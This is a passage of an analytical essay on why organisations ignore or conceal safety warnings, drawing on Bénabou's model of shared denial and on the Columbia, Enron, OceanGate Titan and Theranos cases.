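Before any report arrives, all five would therefore agree to rules that make bad news hard to suppress, such as protection for whistleblowers or a colleague with the job of arguing against the plan. But once they have denied a report and done the work, a dissenter who proves that the battery is dangerous turns 1.5 of hope into 2.5 of dread, when it is too late to save them the effort. They then have good reason not to listen, which Bénabou calls the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom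 nobody believed.

A warning before the work is done would help all the employees, but only if they all listen. An employee who accepts it while her colleagues carry on gets a payoff of −10, when she could have had −9.5 by ignoring it too. Bénabou notes that people who care strongly enough about hope would not want the warning even if everyone listened.

The curse of Cassandra slightly oversimplifies the case of a battery company. A warning after the work is finished could still stop the launch or start a recall, and spare customers a fire. The five owners in the example ignore that benefit only because their payoffs leave out harm to customers. Owners who expected to pay for the fires would have some reason to listen to a late warning.

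### What the model depends on

The result depends mainly on the assumption that people's expectations about the future affect how they feel now. Without those feelings, the employee whose colleagues deny the danger would get −8 by facing it and −11 by denying it, so denial would never be the better choice. Bénabou also assumes that people can easily fool themselves, have difficulty leaving, and are hurt by others' mistakes. Everyone starts with the same information, so he does not assume that anyone copies colleagues who seem to know more.

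In an experiment by Eil and Rao that Bénabou cites, people who learned how they ranked on intelligence or looks adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. Bénabou adds that the bias disappeared when ranks were assigned at random, which suggests that people resist bad news about themselves rather than bad news in general. In another study he cites, managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers apparently believed their own product was sound.

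Neither finding shows that denial spreads between colleagues, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated beliefs across a whole firm. He does show that the contagion doesn't depend on dread or forgetting. In a variant of his model where people prefer to learn bad news late, ignorance spreads when one person's ignorance adds to the risks others bear.

The model assumes that everyone sees the bad signal. This matters most for the engineer, because at first only she has the test results. The model explains why her colleagues might not want to know the results, but not why she would keep quiet. However, if she correctly guesses how they would react, she can reasonably believe that speaking up is futile and dangerous. Shared denial could therefore be one source of the fear that Sherf and colleagues linked to silence.

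### Staff with their savings in the company

Bénabou predicts more denial when people's outcomes depend more on one another's decisions. Suppose the employee keeps most of her savings outside the company, so that each colleague's work adds or subtracts only 0.5 for her instead of 2. If her colleagues deny the danger, her payoff is now −2.5 if she faces it and −4 if she denies it. She would face the report whatever they did.

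Many employees have a large financial stake in their employer. At Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock. Bénabou cites a report that they could have moved the money at nearly any point, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns owned 30 percent of its stock until the last day.

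Enron is also known as a case of fear. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", according to Bénabou's slides for *Groupthink*. She testified that Enron had a culture of intimidation and that its shaky finances were widely known. But if employees had known and only been afraid to say so, many would presumably have sold their shares quietly. Inertia probably explains part of why they didn't, since some people never look at their pension. Most likely, some employees were afraid to speak, while others were unwilling to look at the company's problems.

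Startup employees have even fewer ways out, because they usually can't sell their shares and lose unvested options if they leave. But an option can't be worth less than nothing, so if an engineer's options will be worthless unless the launch succeeds, going ahead can't reduce their value. She still has a reason to deny the danger, because hoping feels good, but her colleagues' denial doesn't make her options worth less. The model's account of how denial spreads applies more to shares she has already paid for, her job and her reputation.

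Letting employees sell some of their shares early might therefore make bad news easier for them to face. Letting founders do the same requires more caution, because a founder who has already made $2 million from selling shares may find a gamble more attractive.

### Columbia

NASA was 44 years old when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The official inquiry blamed NASA's "strong cultural bias and its optimistic organizational thinking", which Bénabou quotes at the start of his article.

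The slides for *Groupthink* also quote the inquiry's report on why managers did not authorise images of the shuttle in orbit. The managers thought images were not needed, and they had decided that the strike was "merely a maintenance problem long before any analysis had begun". They dismissed the concern before anyone had judged the evidence, and by refusing the images they also avoided finding out whether the strike had done serious damage.

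Much of the model fits NASA. The shuttle programme had a small chance of disaster, specialised careers tied staff to it, and a few leaders made decisions that affected everyone. But a simpler explanation is also possible. Foam had struck earlier shuttles that returned safely, so managers may have sincerely concluded that it was harmless, without dreading the alternative. That was still poor reasoning, because even a hundred safe returns would be consistent with a risk of about 3 percent per flight.

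An organisation can ignore a warning without venture investors, stock options or a founder with a fortune at stake, as NASA did. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) discusses NASA's *Columbia* disaster alongside Enron, the collapse of Barings Bank, the withdrawal of Merck's painkiller Vioxx and a case at Children's Hospital Boston, and names denial of risk as one of three kinds of information problem behind such disasters. None of these organisations was a startup, but all are known for their failures, so they cannot show how often old organisations handle warnings well.

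Startups could still make shared denial more likely. They seem to attract optimists, their employees' shares are hard to sell, and their founders have unusual influence over employees' futures. Bénabou expects "can-do" optimism to help at the entrepreneurial stage and become dangerous once an organisation takes on ventures with more at stake. That may be right for a company whose worst outcome is an unpopular app, but a battery startup with twelve employees can already sell a product that burns down a house.

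Silence is so common at ordinary companies that it is harder to compare them with startups. If 85 percent of employees at ordinary companies have kept quiet about something important at least once, the rate at startups can't be much higher. A useful test would compare young and old companies that make similarly dangerous products, and count how many of the employees who knew of a danger told someone able to act on it.

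## How warnings are dismissed: OceanGate

Employees who speak up may still be overruled. The launch goes ahead either way, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a warning was rejected after weighing the evidence or dismissed without considering it. It helps to ask whether the same reply would have fitted any warning. "The temperature probe was loose" answers only a warning that relied on that probe, while "She has never believed in the product" could be used against a warning about the switch, the wiring or the charger.

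### When a warning justifies delay

A company does not have to be sure that a warning is right before it delays a launch. Delay is worthwhile if the harm it would avoid, multiplied by the chance that the warning is right, exceeds the cost of waiting.

Suppose a faulty switch in the battery company's product would cause fires that do $300 million of damage, and fixing it would take six weeks and cost $6 million. The delay is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2 percent chance of being right, since 2 percent of $300 million is $6 million. The engineer puts the chance at 20 percent, so she expects $60 million of harm, ten times the cost of waiting. The founder puts it at 1 percent, so she expects $3 million of harm and prefers to launch on time.

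The founder has followed the rule correctly and has nothing to hide. If her 1 percent were accurate, she would be right to launch. Her faith in the product has lowered one figure, and the wrong decision follows honestly from it. (She could also get the harm figure wrong, by counting only what the company itself would have to pay.)

She can also test the switch before deciding. Suppose two hundred trials cost $500,000 and would settle whether the switch is faulty. On her own estimate, launching without the trials would cost $3 million on average. Testing first would cost $560,000 on average, which covers the trials and a 1 percent chance of needing the $6 million fix. She could justify skipping the trials only if she thought the warning had less than about a 1 in 600 chance of being right. Honest optimism can therefore excuse a launch much more easily than a refusal to run a cheap test.

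### Most warnings are false alarms

Managers may object that most warnings turn out to be wrong, and that a company that acted on all of them would never ship anything. A company that received forty warnings a year and stopped for six weeks over each, one at a time, would need more than four and a half years to get through a single year's warnings.

But the rule does not require a company to act on every warning. A warning that the paint will fade does not justify much delay, even if it is certain to be true. And a high rate of false alarms does not make it safe to ignore serious warnings. If one fire warning in twenty is right, the battery company would spend $120 million on twenty delays to avoid $300 million of damage. The policy would be a good one even though nineteen of the delays would look like a waste afterwards.

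If only one fire warning in a hundred were right, the company would spend $600 million to avoid the same damage, and the objection would hold. The objection therefore depends on how often earlier warnings of the same kind were wrong. A company can know that only if it investigated them, because if it dismissed them all, it knows only how many have not come true yet.

### The inspection of Titan

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, sold trips to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres deep in the North Atlantic. Its submersible, *Titan*, had a carbon-fibre cylinder between two titanium domes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) says deep-diving submersibles are typically steel or titanium spheres, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Stockton Rush, the co-founder and chief executive, was also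 OceanGate's chief pilot and main investor.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. In January 2018, OceanGate's engineers were about to hand over the first *Titan* to the operations staff. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected it and listed 26 components that needed correction or attention. He wanted the company to deal with them before anyone used the vessel in trials.

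The next day, 19 January, Lochridge argued for more tests of the hull in a two-hour meeting with Rush and three other managers. Rush told him, "No-one is dying under my watch - period", and called the project one of the safest things he would ever do, according to the transcript described in BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. Rush also said that he would not force anyone to join his "religion", and that Lochridge's idea of the right approach was the opposite of his own. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, and the termination letter cited an impasse over the hull.

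Lochridge's concern reached Rush, who had the most power to act on it and spent two hours on it. But the US Coast Guard found that OceanGate never formally answered the inspection report or acted on it. A chief executive may reasonably fire a manager whose methods he rejects, but that does not settle whether a hull is strong enough. By calling the disagreement a matter of religion, Rush also made more testing seem irrelevant, since tests cannot settle a difference of faith.

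OceanGate later addressed part of the concern. In June 2018, before anyone made a deep dive in *Titan*, it lowered the submersible to 4,000 metres with nobody aboard. However, a hull that weakens with use can survive its first deep dive and fail on a later one. OceanGate built a second hull in 2020 and 2021, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the company did not know how many repeated dives that one would last either.

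### A complaint nobody investigated

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that OceanGate had fired him for raising safety concerns. The Seaman's Protection Act forbids such retaliation. In June OceanGate sued him, alleging that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by sharing information with OSHA.

The OSHA investigator later told the US Coast Guard that the lawsuit had been "a big red flag", because companies use such suits to intimidate people who complain. But the investigator had a backlog, and OSHA never started investigating, although both sides had sent in their evidence. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December, citing the emotional toll of the legal fight and the lack of progress. OSHA had e-mailed a Coast Guard officer about the case in February, but the officer no longer handled such complaints and never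 received the message.

Although Lochridge took his concerns outside the company, no one independent evaluated his evidence. Coast Guard investigators called this a missed opportunity because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its *Titanic* plans.

### Faulting the critic

Rob McCallum, an expedition leader who had advised OceanGate, urged Rush in 2018 to have an independent body certify *Titan*. Rush replied that he was tired of industry players who used safety arguments to keep out new entrants, and that he had heard "baseless cries" about killing someone far too often (Fortune, 2024). He took the warning as "a serious personal insult", according to RNZ. McCallum said the exchange ended when OceanGate's lawyers threatened legal action.

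Established companies sometimes benefit from rules that keep rivals out. Submersible operators told the US Coast Guard that its restrictions, including a 150-foot depth limit for the passenger submersibles it inspects, were stifling new ventures, and its investigators recommended a review. But a critic with a selfish motive can still be right that a hull is unsafe. *Titan* had so far made only shallow test dives, so its record did not show that the warnings were baseless.

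In April 2019 Karl Stanley, who runs his own submersible, dived with Rush to 3,760 metres in *Titan* and heard sharp cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. He e-mailed Rush that the sounds suggested a flaw that the pressure was making worse, and later asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned as many as five more dives to collect data and gain experience, but named no such result. The Daily Beast's *How a Bogus Lawsuit Led to the Titan Sub Tragedy* quotes another reply, in which Rush told Stanley to think twice before giving opinions on subjects in which he was "not fully versed". Stanley wrote in their e-mails that he had more relevant experience than anyone else Rush could have asked.

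Less than six weeks after Stanley's first e-mail, a pilot shone a flashlight behind the hull's lining and found a crack in the carbon fibre. It was about four feet long and ran a third of the way around.

Antonella Wilby, a contractor who worked on navigation, raised concerns about the second hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as *Titan* neared the surface after its eightieth dive. Wilby testified that when she passed on a customer's worry about the bang, a director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", according to Good Morning America's *Titan passenger said he understood risk if something went wrong*. The director added that OceanGate's people were "cowboys" and many people could not handle that.

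Wilby attributed the remark about her mindset to Amber Bay, the director of administration. Bay said she did not recall it, and that Rush had dismissed Wilby for behaving "erratically" and disturbing the crew, according to GeekWire. Bay also said the company noted Wilby's concerns at the time, according to CBS News. The US Coast Guard accepted Wilby's version, though its report does not name the director. If the remark was as Wilby described it, it brushed her concerns aside, because her mindset had no bearing on the condition of the hull. Wilby then considered going to the board of directors but decided against it when a colleague warned that her confidentiality agreement might allow OceanGate to sue her, according to Del Rey's *Titan sub hearings live*.

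Lochridge seems to have expected to be called timid. In a 2018 e-mail to McCallum that 1News (2023) quotes, he worried about looking like "a tattletale" and stressed that he was bold when work was dangerous, then called *Titan* an accident waiting to happen. A company that sells adventure has reason to hire bold people, so being called timid is damaging there, and anyone who asks for a delay risks it.

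Rush's talk of religion also fits the "cultic startup", a concept that Bort and Wiklund (2026) propose in *A Conceptualization of the Cultic Startup* for some companies that promise to change the world. They have not yet tested it on data, and they leave open whether such companies produce both more spectacular successes and more catastrophic failures.

### The engineer who refused

One objection at OceanGate did change a decision. In the spring of 2019, the director of engineering told Rush that the first hull was flexing too much and that its alarms suggested serious damage. He refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* expedition. According to Lochridge, the same director had been hostile to Lochridge's warnings a year earlier.

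Rush responded by scheduling more test dives, and a check before one of them revealed the crack. The expedition did not go ahead, but OceanGate told its customers only about problems with the support ship. Without proof that the hull would fail, the director of engineering had insisted that the company show it was safe, and his job gave him the authority to withhold approval until it did.

OceanGate fired him that July. He testified that Rush told him two board members blamed him for not realising the hull was compromised, and that either he or Rush had to go.

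His last successor left early in 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much, and Rush did not fill the post before that summer's dives. The US Coast Guard concluded that Rush left it empty so that nobody could block the expedition. OceanGate may simply have been short of money, since it was then asking its staff to defer their pay. Whatever the reason, no engineer had the authority to refuse the dives that summer.

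### What the earlier dives showed

Rush's main answer to people who doubted the hull was a monitoring system. Eight acoustic sensors detected sounds such as breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. Rush expected the hull to become noisy before it failed, which would give the pilot time to surface. This argument addressed the evidence rather than anyone's character, and a test could have shown whether it was right. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had never shown by testing that the warning would come early enough. An engineer at the University of Washington who had worked on the project told the Coast Guard that the system could track a hull's condition between dives but could not predict a failure during one.

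Rush chose the alarm levels himself. Between 30 and 50 loud sounds turned a bar on the screen yellow, and more than 50 turned it red. He rejected his engineers' request for an audible alarm. Employees said that a yellow bar meant the pilot should abort the dive, but the US Coast Guard found no such written rule and no dive aborted because of the system. On Rush's solo dive to 3,939 metres in December 2018, each sensor recorded 153 acoustic events. OceanGate announced afterwards that the dive had completely validated its engineering.

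The system did provide a warning between dives. The second hull went quiet during the 2021 season and became noisy again in 2022, the pattern Rush had said would signal danger. After the bang on the eightieth dive, the strain readings also shifted. Water pressure at a given depth hardly varies between dives, so a change in how much the hull deforms at that depth is a sign that the hull itself has changed. OceanGate plotted strain against elapsed time instead of depth, which hid the shift, and it did not hire anyone to analyse the data properly.

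OceanGate then left *Titan* uncovered in a parking lot in Newfoundland from July 2022 until February 2023, in temperatures as low as −17°C. Carbon-fibre hulls are supposed to stay in a controlled environment, and repeated freezing and thawing may have weakened this one. The storage company had quoted $1,750 for a cover. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, values the submersible and its launch platform at about $4.2 million. If *Titan* accounted for only half of that, a 1-in-1,200 chance of saving the vessel would have made the cover worth buying, even before counting the people inside.

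On 18 June 2023 *Titan* imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres on its way to the *Titanic* wreck. Rush, three paying passengers and a *Titanic* expert died instantly.

### Misjudging the odds, or avoiding them

Rush probably believed in *Titan*. According to another Fortune (2024) report, his co-founder, Guillermo Sohnlein, recalled that Rush wanted to be the first person to dive in it so that if anything went wrong, it would happen to him. Rush also advanced the company $1.85 million in its last year. He seems to have underestimated the probability of harm, like the founder who puts the chance of a fire at 1 percent, rather than ignored harm that he would suffer himself.

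That defence is weaker for the checks he turned down. An audible alarm would have cost little, and plotting the strain data against depth would have taken little effort. A person who sincerely thinks a danger is unlikely has no good reason to refuse information that is so easy to get, unless he would rather not know. That would fit Bénabou's model, in which people avoid bad news because dread is unpleasant. The US Coast Guard could not say whether OceanGate had failed to review the 2022 readings, misunderstood them or wilfully ignored them. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that the NTSB found the company did not know *Titan* was damaged.

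Some passengers had also accepted the danger. One former passenger testified that diving in *Titan* "was never supposed to be safe". Adults are entitled to take such risks, and OceanGate's waivers mentioned death and called the vessel experimental. But the customers waiting for the 2019 expedition could not weigh the crack in the first hull, because nobody told them about it.

### Three investigations

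In its August 2025 report, the US Coast Guard found that the deaths were preventable and named eight primary causes. Most concern the design, testing and upkeep of the hull, but one is that OceanGate used firings and the threat of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. If Rush had survived, the investigators would have recommended that the Department of Justice consider criminal charges.

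The report makes fourteen safety recommendations. Under them, the Coast Guard would require American submersibles that carry anyone besides the owner to meet recognised construction standards, and it would stop classing submersibles as research vessels, a status that had let OceanGate avoid inspection. Operators would file a dive plan and an emergency plan in advance. Only one recommendation deals with employees who give warnings. It calls for an agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard on how to handle their complaints. OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared mailbox that Coast Guard staff monitor around the clock.

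The NTSB reached a narrower conclusion in October 2025, that the probable cause was an inadequate engineering process, which never established the hull's strength or durability. Its list of safety issues also includes the flawed analysis of the hull data and weak regulation, but not the treatment of staff who objected. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada came closer to the Coast Guard's view, finding that the company's structure, power dynamics, and social and psychological factors had hindered risk management.

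The NTSB's account, taken alone, implies that better engineering would have prevented the disaster. But OceanGate had fired at least two employees who asked for it, so the Coast Guard's account helps explain why the engineering stayed poor. It is harder to say how much of this was due to optimism, because the Coast Guard blames financial pressure and customers' expectations as well as Rush's overconfidence, and a pessimist under the same financial pressure might have dived too.

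The warnings about the first hull also proved only partly right. Lochridge and Stanley had doubted a hull that OceanGate retired in 2019, and a different hull imploded. Whether Rush dismissed their warnings depends on how he answered them at the time. Telling Stanley that he was not fully versed in the subject did not answer a question about when to stop, and that would be true even if *Titan* had never failed.

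### Staff who enjoyed the attacks

Employees can come to share a habit of dismissing concerns, and even enjoy it. *When hype collides with morality* (Hampel and Dalpiaz, 2025) is a study of a financial technology company over several years of hype and very fast growth. Its leaders had presented growth as something to pursue whatever the consequences. Employees developed what Hampel and Dalpiaz call "antagonistic excitement", an enthusiasm for defying outside norms. When crowds protested against the company's rule-breaking, one employee was thrilled. "You live off that adrenaline," the employee said (quoted in Hampel's article *The hidden cost of startup buzz*, Imperial College London).

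This excitement helped create a "hubristic culture", in which employees felt entitled to break rules without caring about the consequences. The company regularly let customers down, regulators fined it increasingly often, and press coverage grew more hostile. Staff enjoyed the criticism, so it did not prompt them to change. Under the rule for delay, an outside warning should raise a company's estimate of the danger. If employees take the warning as proof that they are disrupting an industry, it may lower the estimate instead. Similarly, Rush replied to McCallum that defying "the submersible orthodoxy" was the nature of innovation.

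The financial company changed once its survival was at risk. It replaced growth at all costs with growth it could sustain over the long term, which made employees consider how customers and regulators would react, and it regained its legitimacy. But Imperial College London notes that the company later left its market because of new regulations.

This study covers one company and doesn't compare it with a similar company that kept its old culture, so the fines and the threat of closure might have forced better conduct whatever the leaders said about growth. Those penalties and threats also gave the company repeated evidence that something was wrong while it still had time to recover. Submersible companies have fewer chances to learn this way. OceanGate got one more chance after its first hull cracked without killing anyone.

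## How warnings are concealed: Theranos

OceanGate dismissed warnings, but it also concealed evidence by not telling its customers about the crack in its first hull. Concealment differs from dismissal and overoptimism in how much the leaders know.

Suppose the chief executive of the battery company receives the engineer's results. If she studies them and puts the chance of fires at 1 percent when the evidence supports 20, she is overoptimistic. If she refuses to read them because the engineer is a pessimist, she is dismissing the concern, and may know almost nothing about the switch. If she reads them and then sends a bicycle maker a test report that omits the failures, she is concealing the failures. She could do that while sincerely believing that the switch is safe, perhaps because she expects the bicycle maker to panic. A leader doesn't have to agree with a warning to conceal it, but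 she does have to know about it and know that someone else would take it seriously.

Elizabeth Holmes argued at her trial that she had believed in the technology of Theranos, the blood-testing startup she founded in 2003 at age 19. She had promised a small machine that could run any blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, then her romantic partner, joined the company in 2009 and became its president. In September 2013 Theranos began selling tests to the public in Walgreens drugstores. Its own machine, the Edison, never ran more than twelve kinds of test on patients, and the lab used other companies' machines for most of the rest.

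The trials of Holmes and Balwani produced the best public evidence of what they knew. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the federal appeals court summarised it in an opinion reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's Supreme Court petition. The *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, has more detail but is the prosecution's account.

### When a hopeful claim becomes fraud

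Founders often sell unfinished products, and many of their forecasts turn out wrong. Wire fraud, the main charge against Holmes and Balwani, is a scheme to get money by deception over phone lines or the internet, so an honest mistake in a forecast does not qualify.

Extreme overoptimism might explain the revenue forecast Holmes gave in 2010, but not her later figures. That year she told the supermarket chain Safeway to expect Theranos to take in $223 million in 2011, and it took in about $500,000. By late 2014, with three-quarters of the year gone, she was telling investors to expect $140 million for 2014. Theranos earned $150,000 that year, so the forecast was more than 900 times too high, and Holmes received regular reports on the company's finances. She had also made a false claim about past revenue, which hope for the future cannot explain. In December 2013 she told an investment fund,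 PFM, that Theranos had already earned over $200 million from military and pharmaceutical work, when it had earned about $10 million.

Holmes's claims about the technology changed in the same way. On appeal, her lawyers said that Ian Gibbons, a biochemist at Theranos, had told her in 2010 that a newer machine, the 4.0, could run any test. The U.S. Attorney's Office replied that his slides described what the machine "will be capable" of doing. Holmes showed PFM another prototype, the minilab, and said that Theranos was already using it on patients, which it never did.

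Holmes also admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written, and strengthening the conclusions, before sending them to Walgreens in 2010. One of the logos was Pfizer's. Pfizer had rejected a Theranos report as "not believable", but investors saw its logo on a favourable report.

Judge Nguyen described the company's claimed achievements as "half-truths and outright lies". The appeal was mostly about which evidence the jury should have heard, so her opinion contains no general test for when hope becomes fraud. But she wrote that prosecutors did not need evidence that the Edison was unreliable to prove that Holmes had lied about money, other companies' machines, Walgreens, the military and the drug companies. Holmes could therefore have believed that the machine would one day work and still have committed fraud.

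In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. The jurors could not agree on three counts about investors who bought shares in late 2013, and they acquitted her on all four counts about patients. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

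The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025 and issued an amended opinion that December. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, a request still pending in January (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*, 2026).

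Holmes was convicted only of deceiving investors, although patients faced the physical danger. Theranos sent one woman results suggesting that she was about to miscarry when her baby was healthy, and wrongly told another that she had HIV. The jurors had to decide whether Holmes had schemed to defraud patients, so acquitting her on those charges does not mean that they trusted the tests.

### The early engineers and the chemist

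Theranos employees objected long before the company had its first Walgreens customer. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) describes how ten of its scientists and engineers tried to prevent harm. Most of the book's details about them come from *Bad Blood*, by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company.

Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, learned that Theranos was running a pilot study for Pfizer in which terminally ill cancer patients would use an early machine at home. She asked Holmes to pause the study until the machine was reliable. Holmes refused, saying that large drug companies wanted the system, and told Arriola to consider whether Theranos was the right place for her. Arriola resigned.

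Aaron Moore, an engineer, noticed that engineers and chemists each tested their own part of the machine but nobody tested the whole. After informally testing how people handled it, he concluded that elderly patients could not be expected to use it flawlessly every day. He told Holmes and his boss. When he kept complaining, his boss told him to find a place where he could be "a big fish in a small pond". He left in June 2008. Justin Maxwell, a software designer, resigned with a letter that urged Holmes to treat the company's "cultural disease" and recommended management books.

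Gibbons led or co-led the chemistry group from 2005 to 2010. His data suggested that blood tests were rarely as accurate in the machine as on the laboratory bench. He argued against accepting a lower standard for the machine, and clashed with the engineer leading its development, whose project was under pressure to move faster. The company later used the Edison to test patients anyway, and Holmes's lawyers used Gibbons's hopeful slides in her defence.

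These early answers look more like dismissal than concealment, since an honest founder in a hurry might have given them too. Holmes and the managers knew of the objections, but McGinn's account never shows them addressing the evidence.

By the summer of 2013, Walgreens had made its next payment to Theranos depend on a September launch. By November, Theranos had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed test development, told Holmes that the latest Edison still had problems. Holmes replied that she had made a promise to the customer and did not have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned, as did several other scientists. By the launch date, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its own machine.

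### One failure in four

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from university. Before testing a patient's blood, she ran a quality control, a sample whose true value the lab already knew. The machine passed if its result fell within two standard deviations of that value. A sound machine should fail this check by chance about one time in twenty, but Cheung testified that the Edison machines failed about one time in four.

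The lab was not supposed to use a machine that had just failed a check, but switching machines did not fix the cause of the failures. If every attempt has a 25 percent chance of failing, a lab that tries twice will get at least one pass 94 percent of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the machine will measure the next sample correctly.

Staff also deleted inconvenient readings. Suppose the true value is 20 and anything from 16 to 24 passes. Six readings of 19, 20, 21, 22, 33 and 35 average 25, which fails. Deleting the last two as outliers brings the average down to 20.5, which passes. But nobody knows the true value for a patient's blood, so nobody can tell which readings to delete. According to McGinn, an Edison once failed twice before a vitamin D test, and a colleague from the research lab deleted two readings, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung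 testified that this happened often, and that nobody had defined what counted as an outlier.

When the lab cleared the Edison for hepatitis C tests, Cheung refused to use it on a patient's sample and used a commercial kit instead. She took her concerns to Balwani, who told her to decide whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014.

Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the Theranos board member George Shultz, worked on the same machines. In one experiment, the Edison detected 65 percent of samples infected with syphilis on the first run and 80 percent on the second, while the company's validation report put the figure at 95 percent. At the first run's rate, the test would miss 35 of every 100 infected people, compared with about 5 at the reported rate.

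Shultz also objected to how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which an outside agency sends every lab samples to analyse in its normal way. Theranos reported results from commercial machines, although it often ran patients' tests on the Edison. The Edison and the commercial machines gave very different results for vitamin D. Shultz described the practice to a New York State health official, using a pseudonym and not naming the company, and the official called it "a form of PT cheating".

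Shultz had already met Holmes, who sent him to a vice-president, Daniel Young. Young eventually conceded that "sometimes Elizabeth exaggerates in an interview setting", which did not explain a false number in a validation report. Shultz wrote to Holmes again. Balwani replied, reprimanding him severely, and Shultz resigned.

Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, had the standing that Cheung and Shultz lacked. He was a doctor who had run a children's hospital laboratory, and he was responsible for making sure results were fit for patient care. He repeatedly told Holmes and Balwani that tests were inaccurate, and testified that they pressed him to find other explanations when doctors complained. He resigned in November 2014. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year. In practice, no one filled the post that could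 have stopped the work, as at OceanGate after its last director of engineering left.

### Keeping the evidence apart

Of the employees named so far, seven resigned, and each took some knowledge of the machine's faults with them. Staff who stayed often knew only about their own part of the work. According to McGinn, Maxwell complained that Theranos kept information in separate departments. A chemist could see that a test was inaccurate without knowing whether the engineers had fixed the machine, and both might be unaware of what Holmes was telling investors.

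The board was poorly placed to notice failed controls. In October 2015 it had twelve members, including Holmes and Balwani, and only four had any technical background: a mathematician, an industrial engineer and two doctors. Directors who relied on Holmes, the chief executive, for information would have heard about such failures only if she chose to tell them or an employee went to them directly.

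PFM, an investor, sent Theranos two pages of questions in January 2014 about exactly what its technology could do, and Theranos answered that it had no limitations. Theranos also invited important visitors to watch a machine test their blood. The machine ran what staff called a "null protocol", while employees secretly analysed some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes told *Fortune* magazine in 2014 that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies, then sent the article to investors, who could easily have taken it for independent evidence. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, she also led regulators in 2013 on a route through the laboratory that passed only other companies' machines.

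Text messages show that Holmes and Balwani understood what outsiders didn't know. In 2015 Balwani suggested telling people about the company's large conventional laboratory because it "will shock people". This is strong evidence of concealment, regardless of what Holmes hoped the Edison might become.

Theranos used lawyers and secrecy agreements against former employees who began to talk. In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that Carreyrou was investigating, and by May they had identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his likely sources. Theranos threatened to sue Cheung for breaking a nondisclosure agreement she had signed on leaving. It threatened Shultz too, and his parents ran up large legal bills helping him. Holmes later testified that she had been "aggressive" and claimed to regret it.

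Some of the evidence is permanently lost. A grand jury demanded a working copy of the database that, according to Holmes, held all patients' results and quality control data. The government received a copy it could not open, and Theranos shut down the original four days later. The trial judge blamed the loss on deliberate actions by others, including Theranos's lawyers, and thought it speculative that the data would have helped Holmes. Without the data, nobody can count how many patients received wrong results.

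### A reporter and an inspection

Cheung and Shultz both spoke to Carreyrou despite the threats, and Shultz gave him documents. The *Wall Street Journal* published his article on 15 October 2015. Holmes responded on live television that Theranos could run every test it offered on its own machine, although the company had stopped using that machine on patients by July.

Cheung had also e-mailed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced that September and returned in November. In a letter to the company, CMS (2016) listed five serious breaches of federal requirements. The worst concerned hematology, the analysis of blood cells, and put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning it was likely to cause serious harm or death. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more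 than 17,000 American laboratories had hematology deficiencies.

The Edison could not run hematology tests, so that finding was about other machines. But the inspectors also supported what Cheung had seen, citing the laboratory for having no quality control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, about a month after she resigned. Theranos answered that it had run controls before then. CMS accepted this but said the company had not explained how it decided what counted as a pass. Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection had vindicated the concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised with her in early 2014.

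Patients were slower to learn the details. CMS published a letter about the inspection in January 2016 but would not release the list of problems until it had approved the company's plan to correct them, according to KQED. Theranos said publicly that the findings did not reflect the laboratory's current state and that the most serious one applied only to hematology. In March, Fortune (2016), citing the unreleased findings, reported that 81 patients over six months had received hematology results without adequate quality control.

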